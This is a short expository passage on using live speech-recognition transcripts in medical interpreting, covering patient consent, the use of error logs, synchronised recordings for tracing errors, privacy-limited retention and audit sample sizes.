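Live transcription sends the conversation through software that may run on another company's computers. Patients and clinicians should know this before the consultation starts, including whether anyone keeps the audio or text. Patients should be able to refuse the transcript and still have an interpreter. The US rules require language services to protect patients' privacy but do not set out a consent procedure for live transcripts.

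A log that shows which errors the speech recognition software caused also records every mistake the interpreter makes. If employers use it for discipline, interpreters may refuse to take part in audits or stop reporting errors, so both sides should agree beforehand on how the log will be used.

To trace an error, investigators need synchronised recordings of the speech, the interpretation and the screen. The final transcript is not enough because the displayed text can change. In Bereznaya's study, the display sometimes changed a correct "123%" to "3%". Someone with only the final transcript would conclude that an interpreter who said "123%" had rejected a wrong number, when the interpreter may have read the correct one before it changed.

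Keeping complete recordings of medical consultations creates a privacy risk. One compromise is to delete them after a short period unless someone reports an error, and to keep a sample for audits with everyone's consent. If each consultation contains ten names, numbers or terms worth checking and 4% of these are wrong on the screen, auditors need about 148 consultations to find 59 wrong items. They need more if a few interpreters handle most of the consultations.
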